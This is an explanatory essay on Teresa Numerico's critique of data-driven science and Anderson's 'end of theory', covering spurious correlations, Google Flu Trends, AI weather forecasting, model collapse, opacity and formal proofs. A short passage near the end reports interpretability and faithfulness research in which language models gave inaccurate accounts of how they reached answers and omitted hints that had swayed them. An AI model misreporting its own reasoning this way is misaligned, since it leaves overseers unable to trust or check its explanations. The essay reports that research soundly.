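# Teresa Numerico's critique of data-driven knowledge and the "end of theory"

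## What was the "end of theory" claim, and how did Teresa Numerico come to answer it?

Teresa Numerico is a philosopher of science at Roma Tre University in Rome who writes about data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the American technology magazine Wired, published the essay "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". He argued that scientists with enough data can stop building models and looking for causes, because computers will find patterns that are good enough to act on. Numerico has argued against this idea in much of her work since 2018. She thinks Anderson misunderstood what data are, and that his idea does harm when the data are about people, since lenders, courts and employers use such patterns to make decisions about them.

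The dispute concerns the difference between correlation and causal explanation. Suppose a café owner notices that she sells more soup on days when many customers carry umbrellas. This is a correlation, meaning that the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A causal explanation would identify what produces the soup sales, presumably cold wet weather, which also brings out the umbrellas. The correlation is enough for deciding at eleven in the morning how many pots to make. But it won't help her sell more soup, since handing out free umbrellas would not increase sales, and it may fail without warning if she moves the café into a covered shopping centre. Machine learning automates the search for such patterns. A programmer gives the computer three years of daily records rather than a rule about umbrellas, and the computer fits a mathematical function that estimates pots sold from a new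 day's umbrella count, temperature and weekday.

### Anderson's argument

Anderson started from the statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. A model here is a simplified account of how some part of the world works. Scientists think one up, derive predictions from it and test them by experiment. *The End of Theory?*, a hostile reply posted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) on 26 June 2008, quotes Anderson's description of these models as mostly "systems visualized in the minds of scientists". Anderson then argued that scientists had put up with wrong models because they had nothing better, and that abundant data now gave them something better. Scientists learn early that correlation does not prove causation, so they look for the mechanism behind a pattern before they trust it. Anderson argued that with data on the new scale,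 they could skip the mechanism.

He illustrated that scale in a radio interview about the essay, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*. All the words a person hears in a lifetime come to less than a terabyte of text. Google was then processing a petabyte, or a thousand terabytes, every 72 minutes.

Google was also Anderson's main example. He said older search engines were designed to work out what a page was about, which was hopeless for the whole internet. Google's PageRank method instead used links, ranking a page high if other high-ranking pages linked to it. Google could do this without knowing why people linked to the page.

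His other example was the biologist Craig Venter, who was sequencing the DNA in samples of seawater and air. A bucket of water goes into the machines and out come millions of gene sequences from everything that was living in it. Where a sequence matches nothing on record, Venter can count a new species without having seen the organism or knowing how it lives. He can then look for statistical links, for instance that two unknown organisms both seem to use photosynthesis. (Someone must already know what the genes for photosynthesis look like, which Anderson passes over.)

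The interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, asked how any of this could apply to psychology, and Anderson pointed to markets. Nobody can understand millions of buyers and sellers at once, he said, but one can measure what they do. Anderson had been blunter in his essay. Bowker (2014), in *The Theory/Data Thing*, quotes Anderson's call to do away with every theory "of human behavior, from linguistics to sociology".

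Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how scientists classify and store information, criticizes Anderson but makes a better case for correlation than Anderson did. A shop does not need to know whether a customer is male or female, straight or queer, to recommend products. It can use the customer's purchases and those of people who bought similar things, which avoids marketers' stereotypes. Some geneticists likewise link diseases to genetic clusters without using ethnic categories they do not believe in. Bowker grants that this approach has "much virtue" if science is about acting effectively in the world. But he objects that it narrows what it means to know something, and that categories such as class or sex continue to have real effects whether or not a database includes them.

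### How literally did he mean it?

Anderson seems to have meant the claim less literally than his headline suggested. In the interview he admitted to "a little overstatement for effect" and asked to delete the word "obsolete". He now described an extra option for science, a new instrument like the telescope. Researchers could begin with the data, find correlations and work with those for the time being: "Causation some day will come. Theory some day will follow." He added that Darwin, too, had started out as a collector of specimens.

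Wired attributed to Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, an update of Box's maxim: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig calls this a silly statement that he never made and does not agree with. His actual point, which still involved a model, was that if the model is going to be wrong anyway, one might as well have a computer learn it quickly from data instead of having a person derive it laboriously. Norvig also reports that when he met Anderson later that summer and asked about the essay, Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction." This is only Norvig's recollection, and he had a grievance, but it fits what Anderson said on the radio.

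The "end of theory" has two readings. On the strong reading, science with enough data can permanently do without models, hypotheses and causal explanation. On the weak reading, data can come before hypotheses, so researchers may search a large data set without knowing what they are looking for and explain later what they find. The weak reading is hard to object to, and Norvig accepts something close to it. He thinks Anderson spotted a real change in how scientists work. He rejects the strong reading, using the example of a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses. One may predict that it will land heads about half the time, but only on the theory that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on coins.

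Canali and Ratti, writing about causal inference from big data, give a reason for philosophers to take the strong reading seriously. They observe that people often dismiss the provocative version, yet similar arguments are in the background of research programmes in the life and health sciences. The interview also shows how easily the weak reading turns back into the strong one. Anderson had dropped "obsolete", but he still held that "correlation is enough", and he said the Google approach might let people "act in the absence of knowledge". A theory that arrives some day is not much use to the people affected by those actions.

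### Numerico's route to the question

Numerico trained as a historian of computing. Her *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a philosophy degree from La Sapienza in Rome, with a dissertation on the birth of computability theory, and a doctorate at Bari on Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out in the 1930s what a computing machine can and cannot do. She published a book on Turing and machine intelligence in 2005. In 2007, a year before Anderson presented Google as a model for science, she published *Web Dragons*, a book on search engines, with Ian Witten and Marco Gori, and wrote most of its chapter on who controls information. She joined Roma Tre in 2008 and became associate professor there in 2014. In October 2013 she spoke in Paris on "Cybernetics control and Big Data".

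Numerico answered Anderson directly five years later, in *Dati, modelli e interpretazioni* ("Data, Models and Interpretations"; Numerico, 2018). The paper is mainly about "distant reading", a method of literary criticism in which computers analyse far more novels than any critic could read. The Italian scholar Franco Moretti made the method famous at the Stanford Literary Lab. Numerico wanted literary scholars to examine the assumptions built into such tools, and she took Anderson as the best-known spokesman for the view that this is unnecessary. (She calls him a co-founder of Wired, which he was not.) She summarises his essay fairly, on the strong reading, as claiming that theories are always partial and in the end incorrect, so tight correlations across huge data sets can replace the causal explanations that models attempt. She replies that people construct data just as they construct theories.

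In 2019 she moved from studying novels to studying society, publishing three papers on machine learning, social networks and big data. In *Politics and epistemology of big data*, Numerico (2019) used as her example the "emotional contagion" study published in 2014, for which Facebook altered users' news feeds to find out whether moods spread. She objected to the belief that researchers can handle social data only by following the output of algorithms that nobody can inspect.

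Numerico set out her critique at length in two works published in 2021. One is the book *Big data e algoritmi* ("Big Data and Algorithms"). Antonelli (2021) reviewed it in an article titled *Una radicale società della digitalizzazione* ("A Radical Society of Digitalisation"), written while the pandemic was pushing work and leisure onto digital platforms, and identified the relation between human beings, power and artificial intelligence as its central theme. The other is *Towards a Critique of Algorithmic Reason* (Numerico, 2021), a paper in English in the philosophy journal *Trópos*. The paper uses the term "algorithmic reason" for the practice of leaving algorithms to abstract from data and interpret them, and draws on the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Hannah Arendt to ask what people lose by it.

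Numerico's most recent full statement of her critique began as a seminar talk in June 2024 to the editors of *Rassegna Italiana di Sociologia*, an Italian sociology journal. Semi (2025) writes in *Presentazione* that the talk persuaded them to publish a round table, in which Numerico wrote an essay, three scholars criticised it and she replied.

In that essay she also writes that artificial intelligence can be useful in many fields, but that she will concentrate on systems that make predictions about people's relationships, traits, habits and preferences. The *Trópos* paper lists similar uses: credit scores, insurance premiums, shortlists of job applicants, university admissions and estimates of whether an offender will commit another crime. She mostly leaves alone Anderson's best examples, which were web pages and microbes. It would therefore be a mistake to cite a program that plays Go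 or recognises cats against her, or a bad credit score against Venter. She sometimes goes beyond this scope, though, as when the *Trópos* paper accuses data science of "a complete subversion of the principle of experiment replicability and methodical doubt", a much broader charge that needs far more evidence.

Numerico and Norvig both dislike the slogan, but they disagree about predicting people. Norvig thinks that messy domains full of unpredictable agents "such as human beings" have no simple laws to find. He argues that in these domains it can make sense to predict a new case from the most similar recorded cases, provided the records are dense enough. Numerico concludes from the same unpredictability that such predictions deserve the least trust in these domains.

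### Licklider, Wiener and the older dream

Numerico, a historian, answers an essay about petabytes of data by going back to 1965, when J.C.R. Licklider published *Libraries of the Future*. Licklider was an American psychologist who had directed computing research for the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. He complained that scientists had to read what others had found and fit it to new results themselves, and that no one could read enough. He proposed to put the whole "fund of knowledge" into a computer system and apply all of it to a question at once. He thought people would do better by "controlling and monitoring the processing of information" than by handling the detail themselves. Numerico sees this proposal as the missing link between the computing ideas of the 1940s and data-driven science, because it would have the computer use all the available knowledge, with nothing selected in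 advance, while people supervised instead of reading.

The resemblance is real, but Numerico overstates it. Licklider wrote that the scientist "will still read and think and, hopefully, have insights and make discoveries". She takes "hopefully" as a sign that he doubted whether human insight would still matter, but one adverb is weak evidence for that. She also describes him as looking for correlations, while the passages she quotes mention searching, transforming and matching. Licklider wanted a machine to work through what scientists already thought they knew, including the theories in a library, whereas Anderson wanted to do without those theories.

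Numerico later treats Licklider more favorably. In her essay for *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a special issue of the *Rivista della Corte dei conti*, the journal of Italy's Court of Auditors, he represents partnership between person and machine, as opposed to replacement. His 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis" compared the computer to a colleague whose skills supplement one's own. But the essay also describes OLIVER, a digital assistant that Licklider and Robert Taylor imagined in 1968. It would keep track of what its owner read and bought, who the owner's friends were, and whose opinions the owner valued. This information is much closer to the data Numerico worries about than any library is, although OLIVER was to take notes only at its owner's command.

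Numerico traces Licklider's ideas back to cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central notion was feedback, in which a system adjusts its next action in response to the results of its earlier ones. During the war Wiener had worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would fly, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. Following the historian Peter Galison, Numerico argues that this work blurred the line between pilot and machine. The gunners could not know the pilot's reasons and had only the aircraft's past movements to work from. In 1943 Wiener and two colleagues, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, wrote that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and in living organisms.

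Yet Wiener did not think the mathematics would work for society. Good social statistics, he wrote, need "long runs under essentially constant conditions", but laws, prices and habits change before anyone can collect enough years of figures on crime or borrowing. He called the human sciences "very poor testing-grounds for a new mathematical technique". Numerico points out that data scientists have applied their methods directly to society, the field that Wiener, their forerunner, warned against.

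Anderson presented the end of theory as something the growth of data had forced on science. Numerico's history is useful because it shows that people wanted to hand the reading over to machines decades earlier. Anderson could still be right, since an ambition from 1965 could have been achieved by 2008. Wiener's authority doesn't settle anything about methods he never saw.

His argument would have the same force whoever had made it, and collecting more data does not obviously answer it. Google's petabytes gave Anderson an enormous number of observations, but only from a few years. That may matter little to a shop that refits its model every night, but a good deal more to a lender predicting whether someone will keep up repayments for twenty years.

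## Can data do without theory?

Wiener worried about what happens to a prediction when the world changes, but Numerico's main objection to Anderson concerns an earlier step, how people come to have data. In her 2018 paper on literary data, she argues that Anderson assumes, without defending it, that data are facts anyone can collect while models are researchers' inventions. He therefore trusts data and distrusts models. She replies that people make data too. Somebody decides what to record, where one item ends and the next begins, how to label each item and what to leave out, and these decisions can be as partial as any model. A scientist who works from data without models therefore still relies on a good deal of theory, and she may no longer notice it.

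Numerico's example is the Google Ngram Viewer, an online tool that shows how often a word appeared each year in the books Google has scanned. When she wrote, it covered 1500 to 2008. The curve it draws depends on which books Google scanned, though it looks like a plain fact about the language. The collection is much thinner in some languages than in others. The curve also depends on the software that turns pictures of pages into letters, which made many mistakes that Google had not corrected. In a well-known English example, the software often read "best" as "beft" because the long s of early printing looks like an f. As a result, "best" seemed to become far more popular around 1800, when printers gave up the long s.

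Other losses are harder to spot. The Italian poet Aldo Palazzeschi arranged some of his lines so that their position on the page was part of their meaning. A typed transcription drops this arrangement, and a critic who works only from the file won't know it existed.

She makes the same point about the programs that search the data. Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac of the Stanford Literary Lab studied 2,958 nineteenth-century British novels and checked their findings with a method that groups words into topics "without subjective input from users". Numerico answers that such a program finds the kinds of groups its makers built it to find. Mazzocchi (2021), in *On Big Data*, adds that different algorithms may well find different patterns in the same data, because each is built on its own assumptions about what counts as a pattern.

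Many others share this part of her view. Balazka and Rodighiero (2020), in *Big Data and the Little Big Bang*, also argue that data collection is neither neutral nor objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* describes a position on which something becomes data only when somebody treats it as possible evidence. For example, a tourist's photograph of a plant would become data when a botanist uses it to learn what that species looks like in that valley.

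### Which theory?

The argument defeats Anderson's claim that the numbers speak for themselves. In the *Trópos* paper, Numerico also uses it to challenge his idea that correlation can replace explanation, but it isn't enough for that, because "theory" can mean either the assumptions used to make data or an account of what causes the things the data describe. A thermometer reading rests on a theory of thermometers, for instance that mercury expands steadily as it warms. Someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature from a century of readings relies on that theory but needs no account of what causes the weather. The café owner likewise has to decide whether a parasol counts as an umbrella, but she can then predict soup sales without knowing why people buy soup. Anderson could accept everything Numerico says about how people make data and still hold that causal explanation is unnecessary.

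Two philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy help show where data-driven research still relies on theory. Sabina Leonelli thinks that decisions about how to order and label data can amount to a distinct kind of theory, which she calls classificatory. Wolfgang Pietsch accepts that machine learning needs theoretical assumptions and wants to work out which ones. Neither position implies that we must always know what causes something to predict it usefully.

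Numerico also goes too far when she writes that data are open to prejudice and partial choices "exactly" as models are. Two critics who disagree about why a word became fashionable can still recount its uses and agree on the total. They share a convention about what counts as a word, but that convention doesn't determine how often the word appears.

A better argument for causal theory depends on how people want to use a result. Mazzocchi allows that correlation may be enough in advertising. It is not enough for curing a disease, because a doctor needs to know what will happen if she changes something. He illustrates this with EXPOsOMICS, a project that looks for links between disease and everything a person is exposed to over a lifetime. In one study of this type, on breast and colon cancer, researchers searched large data sets for measurable signs of exposure that correlated with signs of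 disease. They then looked for intermediate signs, which might lie on the path from exposure to illness, and used existing knowledge of metabolism to judge them. For colon cancer, dietary fibre came out as a likely link. The initial search is close to what Anderson recommended, but the correlations it found would not have been enough to justify telling patients to change their diet.

### Patterns that come from size alone

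Numerico's other argument against Anderson is mathematical, and she takes it from Calude and Longo. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), they prove that any large enough database must contain regularities due only to its size, whatever the data are about.

The idea is easiest to see in a theorem that the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927. If you colour each of the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, three evenly spaced numbers will always share a colour. You can see why by trying to avoid this, starting with 4 and 6.

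- Suppose 4 and 6 are both red. Then 5 must be blue, or 4, 5 and 6 would all be red. For the same reason 2 must be blue (because of 2, 4, 6) and so must 8 (because of 4, 6, 8). But now 2, 5 and 8 are all blue.
- Suppose instead that 4 and 5 are red and 6 is blue. Then 3 must be blue (3, 4, 5), so 9 must be red (3, 6, 9), so 7 must be blue (5, 7, 9), so 8 must be red (6, 7, 8), so 2 must be blue (2, 5, 8), so 1 must be red (1, 2, 3). But now 1, 5 and 9 are all red.

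Every other case is one of these with the colours swapped, the order reversed, or both. With only eight numbers, one can avoid having three evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, for example by colouring 1, 2, 5 and 6 red and the rest blue.

Now let the numbers be days, coloured red if a shop's sales rose and blue if they fell. In any nine consecutive days, the owner can find three evenly spaced ones on which sales moved in the same direction, even if a coin toss decided every colour. The general theorem covers any number of colours and any length of pattern, provided the list is long enough.

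Numerico concluded in 2018 that looking for such correlations makes no sense unless one can explain why the ones found are meaningful. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Guaranteeing even a slightly longer pattern takes a much longer list. With two colours, it takes 35 numbers to guarantee four evenly spaced matches, 178 to guarantee five and 1,132 to guarantee six. A shop would normally want far more than six cases before acting on a pattern in its sales. Calude and Longo also conclude that most correlations are spurious, but they count a correlation as spurious if it can turn up in randomly generated data, which can also be true of a correlation that reflects a real connection.

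A statistical example comes closer to what data analysts do. A set of 1,000 unrelated variables contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If an analyst tests each pair for correlation with the usual 5% test, which unrelated variables pass one time in twenty, about 25,000 pairs will pass by chance. An analyst who reports only those pairs will seem to have made thousands of discoveries.

Analysts know this problem well and can reduce it without knowing what causes what. They can test the 25,000 survivors on fresh data, where about 1,250 will pass again, and on a third set, where about 60 will. Or they can start with a stricter test, one that an unrelated pair would pass only once in ten million tries. The risk that even one false pair gets through is then only about 5%, though many weak but real connections will also fail.

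The effect of "more data" also depends on whether it means more variables or more observations. Adding variables creates more pairs and therefore more false matches, while adding observations of the same variables weakens chance correlations. With 100 observations, two unrelated variables will quite often show a correlation of 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match; with 10,000, they will hardly ever exceed 0.03. Numerico writes in the *Trópos* paper that gathering more data goes with more spurious correlations, which is right about extra variables but misleading about extra observations. Calude and Longo themselves conclude, more modestly, that mining large databases can enrich the scientific method but cannot replace it.

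Testing a pattern on fresh data has limits, though. The correlation between umbrellas and soup will pass every time, because the weather connects them. And a pattern that passed last year may still fail next year.

### Google Flu Trends

Numerico's example of failure is Google Flu Trends, which involved both too many candidate patterns and a changing world. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published the official figures about two weeks late, while Google could produce an estimate almost at once.

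Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) examined what went wrong in *The Parable of Google Flu*. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that fitted best. With so many candidates, some were almost bound to fit by chance. The engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, which people in the United States play during the flu season. This detail supports Numerico's argument more than the well-known failure does, because somebody had to know that basketball has nothing to do with flu in order to remove those searches.

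*The Parable of Google Flu* reports that in February 2013 Google Flu Trends, which Google had built to predict CDC reports, was estimating more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, a count that BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* repeated. In *Mistaken Analysis*, Lazer (2014) attributes the errors partly to Google's assumption that the link between searches and flu stayed constant, even though its own search technology kept changing.

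In her essay for the round table that Semi introduced, Numerico draws the lesson that no correlation is significant without further analysis. That is fair, but the failure doesn't show that Google needed a causal theory of flu. Lazer and colleagues got much better results by combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures and adjusting the formula as new reports came in. Their average error was less than half that of Google's estimates alone, and about a quarter lower than that of a forecast using only the CDC's figures. So the searches did contain useful information, but they needed to be checked regularly against reports from doctors.

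### Weather forecasts

The best example for Anderson's view came long after his essay. Since the 1950s, forecasters have used the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the most accurate systems of this kind. In February 2025 it put a machine-learned system, AIFS, into daily service alongside the physics-based one. Its developers fitted AIFS to decades of records instead of writing the equations of the atmosphere into it. AIFS uses the weather now and six hours ago to estimate the weather six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast the following days.

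ECMWF reported that AIFS beat its physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures, including cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that produces a set of forecasts to show the range of likely weather, and again reported gains of up to 20%. On these measures, a model fitted to past weather now predicts better than one built on the equations that explain how weather works.

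But the data on past weather come partly from those equations. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Measurements don't cover every height above every patch of ocean, so ECMWF fills the gaps by running a physical model forward a few hours, correcting the result with measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and aircraft, and running it forward again. ERA5's temperature for a point high above the Pacific in 1985 may therefore depend a good deal on calculation. Each AIFS forecast also starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF produces with its physical model.

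Numerico writes in the 2025 essay that theory is "sunk" in the data and is no less influential for being implicit. ERA5 illustrates this better than Ngram does because the theory in ERA5 is causal. Models helped produce the ERA5 data, whereas Anderson imagined data replacing models.

ECMWF researchers have also tried to do without this help. In December 2024 they described GraphDOP, which they trained only on observations, such as satellite and weather-station readings, with no reconstruction from a physical model. It made useful forecasts up to five days ahead. This supports Anderson's argument, although GraphDOP was still an experiment and had not replaced the established systems. The satellites' builders needed plenty of theory about radiation and instruments, but GraphDOP's developers did not have to supply a theory of the weather.

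Physical theory is most useful when the weather does something new. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues took another forecasting network, FourCastNet, and removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from its training data. The retrained network could not extrapolate from weaker storms to category 5 storms, and underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast them there because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

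Weather also suits this method unusually well. The air follows the same physics as it did in 1985, so old records stay relevant, which is close to the "constant conditions" that Wiener thought society lacked. The success of AIFS is strong evidence that correlations can predict well, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for borrowers or job applicants.

### Training on machine-made data

ERA5 shows that partly computer-made data can be excellent training material, which bears on another of Numerico's claims. She is more pessimistic about generative models, which produce text or images. In her reply to the critics at the round table, she calls it impossible to use entirely synthetic data, generated by other models, for new rounds of training. She thinks the results would inevitably deteriorate.

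Her evidence is a paper that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this several times. The text got steadily worse, and a passage about medieval architecture ended up as a list of jackrabbits. Rare things tend to disappear first. If one word in a thousand is "heron", a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the word could not learn it, and neither could any model trained on that model's output.

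This happens when each generation of text replaces the one before. When Shumailov's team kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept all the original data, added each new batch of synthetic data to it, and found that the models did not collapse.

Those experiments kept some human writing, so they don't fully address Numerico's claim about entirely synthetic data, but other work does. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research trained very small models only on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models learned to write fluent, coherent stories. In November 2025 the French company Pleias released Baguettotron, a small general-purpose language model trained entirely on synthetic text. It is therefore wrong to call such training "impossible". Models can deteriorate when trained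 repeatedly on unchecked output, but developers can reduce that risk by selecting which output they keep.

Numerico's broader point, that these systems depend on human work, is better supported. GPT-4 learned to write stories from things people had written, and Pleias built its synthetic text from Wikipedia articles.

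## Does prediction without explanation count as knowledge?

AIFS, a machine-learned weather system, often predicts a cyclone's track better than a physics-based model, though nobody programmed the physics into it. A forecaster who uses it knows roughly where the storm will go, but it is less clear whether she knows anything about storms. Numerico discussed this problem in her 2021 *Trópos* paper, focusing on predictions about society. She argues that when people leave both the gathering and the interpreting of data to machines, they can no longer properly question a conclusion, repeat the work behind it or take responsibility for how they use it.

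People predicted things they could not explain long before computers. Babylonian astronomers noticed that lunar eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, and used this interval to predict when one might occur. Their surviving tablets show no geometrical model of the Earth's shadow falling on the Moon. They arguably knew something about eclipses, but they could not have said whether a smaller Moon would still go dark. Aristotle, who also used eclipses as an example, distinguished knowing that something happens from knowing why. People can use a reliable correlation to predict that something will happen, and Numerico asks what they lose by stopping there.

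### Husserl, Arendt and the telescope

Numerico begins with *The Crisis of European Sciences*, which Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, wrote in the 1930s. Some mathematicians had been trying to turn all of mathematics into formal rules. Husserl called formal technique legitimate and even necessary, as long as the people using it keep in mind what it is for. A surveyor can rearrange an equation for the area of a field without thinking about the field, but she needs to remember what she is measuring to see that an answer of minus 40 square metres must be wrong.

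Numerico thinks data scientists who study society overlook the social setting their data come from. In her view, they treat the recorded traces of social life as social life itself, and then use an algorithm to select which connections between the traces matter.

Numerico next draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who placed Galileo's telescope at the start of modern science in *The Human Condition* (1958). The telescope showed that the naked eye had misled people about the heavens, so astronomers came to rely on an instrument for part of their seeing, but they still judged for themselves what they saw. In January 1610 Galileo saw small points of light beside Jupiter that changed places from night to night, and he concluded that they were moons. Numerico argues that people now hand this judgement over to algorithms too. A program fitted to Galileo's notes might predict where the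 lights would be the next night without anyone having thought that they were moons.

This contrast is too sharp, as Numerico partly admits. She allows an exception if building and training the machine count as putting human reason into it, but she does not develop the point. People choose what to predict, which records to use and how to score mistakes. In her essay for the round table that Semi introduced, she lists such choices and calls them discretionary. She also makes a better argument there, about the "many hands" that go into a system. So many people make small decisions that none of them sees the combined effect, and it becomes very hard to say who is responsible for it.

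Numerico uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's terms to describe the change from modern science to data science. Modern science, she writes, tried to save phenomena from appearances. An appearance is how something looks from a particular position. For example, seen from Earth, Mars seems to stop every two years or so, drift backwards for a couple of months and then go on. The phenomenon behind this appearance is the Earth overtaking Mars on a faster inner orbit. On Numerico's account, data scientists would record the backward drift and predict the next one without considering the Earth's motion.

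Van Fraassen's work only partly supports Numerico's argument. He has argued since 1980 that science aims at theories that are right about what people can observe, and that a scientist may accept a theory without believing the rest of it. In *Scientific Representation*, the 2008 book that Numerico cites, he also rejects the demand that a complete theory must explain how appearances arise. His main example is quantum mechanics, where physicists predict the results of measurements extremely well but still disagree about what happens during one. Modern science has therefore not always explained the appearances it predicts. But physicists do publish their equations, and other laboratories can test them. Numerico thinks that data science has lost this kind of public control.

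### Two opaque layers

Numerico describes two layers between people and what they are trying to understand. In the first, machines collect and organise the data, because nobody can read billions of records. In the second, an algorithm picks out correlations. People interpret only the output, and Numerico fears that they now accept it much as they once accepted revealed truth. Early modern scientists, by contrast, wanted experiments that others could repeat, so that nobody had to accept a claim because of who made it.

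Part of her worry about doubt is mistaken. She writes that probabilistic results can never be false, because a system that gives something a 95% chance has also allowed for the other 5%. That is true of a single prediction, but not of a large number of predictions taken together. If a forecaster gives a 95% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days and it rains on only 600, his forecasts are wrong. Anyone who kept a record can show this without knowing how he makes the forecasts.

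The worry about replication conflates two reasons why people cannot inspect a system. Its owner may keep it secret, or it may be too complicated to follow even when nothing is secret. In her 2019 paper on big data, Numerico warned of experiments that are very difficult to reproduce. Her example was Facebook's study of emotional contagion, which outsiders could not repeat because only Facebook controlled the feeds. But the study was an experiment on cause and effect with 689,003 randomly chosen users, so it is a poor example of correlation replacing causes. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download an open language model, run it again with the same settings and get the same answer, but still not know how the model produced it.

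In the *Trópos* paper, Numerico proposes transparency, audit and explicability as remedies. Transparency about the data, the aims and the decision mechanism would deal with secrecy. An audit can catch errors even in a system that nobody understands, as the rain record does. Explicability is a stricter requirement, since people would have to be able to follow how the system gets from input to output.

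Researchers can now partly trace how a language model reaches an answer. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces some of the steps inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, its reply instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

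Asking a model for its reasons cannot replace examining its internal workings. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Numerico goes too far when she writes that the opacity of algorithms means "no explanation is ever possible". But this evidence suggests that a law requiring a full explanation of every output would rule out large language models.

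People can't always explain what they know either. The computer scientist Guido Boella likens deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI, to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but cannot fully put into words. His comparison appears in the *Book of Abstracts* (2026) from a conference of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (SIpEIA), where Numerico was also on the programme. An experienced nurse may notice that a child is seriously ill before she can say what she saw. Her colleagues trust her because she has usually been right. They can also ask her to look again, and the hospital can hold her responsible if she ignores what she finds. A good track record can give people the same reason to trust an algorithm, but it doesn't let them ask the algorithm to look again or hold it responsible.

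### The halting problem

Numerico also appeals to mathematical logic, writing that "it is impossible to know when and if a program will stop". This is the halting problem, which goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936. She adds that computers remain subject to such limits, whatever is said about machine learning.

No checker can take any program and any input and always report correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of a program and use the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer was "stops", the contrary program would run forever, and if the answer was "runs forever", it would stop. When given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of what the checker reported, so the checker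 would be wrong.

The proof shows that no single method can correctly determine whether every program stops, but people can still know that some programs do. A program that only prints "hello" will stop, and so will an ordinary trained network that does a fixed number of calculations for each prediction.

The proof also does not limit how accurate statistical predictions can be, because these predictions are allowed to be wrong sometimes. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that such theorems do not determine how much intelligence is possible "if a machine makes no pretence at infallibility". Numerico mentions Turing's view that an intelligent machine must sometimes make mistakes. She asks how anyone will detect the mistakes if they cannot check the process, which is a good question but unrelated to the halting problem.

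In the 1936 paper Turing also proved that no general method can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it has a proof. A system could still find many proofs and miss others. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open mathematical problems and on 6 October 2026 released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that about 63% of these were full solutions.

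### A proof that anyone can check

On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Yang (2026) explains the conjecture in the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* as the idea that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than at its worst. The proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October, and a day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

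A formal proof of this kind breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Anyone can download the Lean version and check it without trusting OpenAI or knowing how the model came up with the auxiliary equation. In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that the opacity of neural networks matters much less when scientists use them to discover something and then justify it by other means. The local smoothing proof is a good example. However, it doesn't support Anderson's position, because a proof is an argument and not a correlation.

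Long before AI, mathematicians also relied on work that nobody could fully grasp. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took tens of thousands of pages to prove, and Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood the proof. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the proof into Lean. While doing so, Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. In this case machines gave people more control over a result, whereas Numerico expected machines to take control away.

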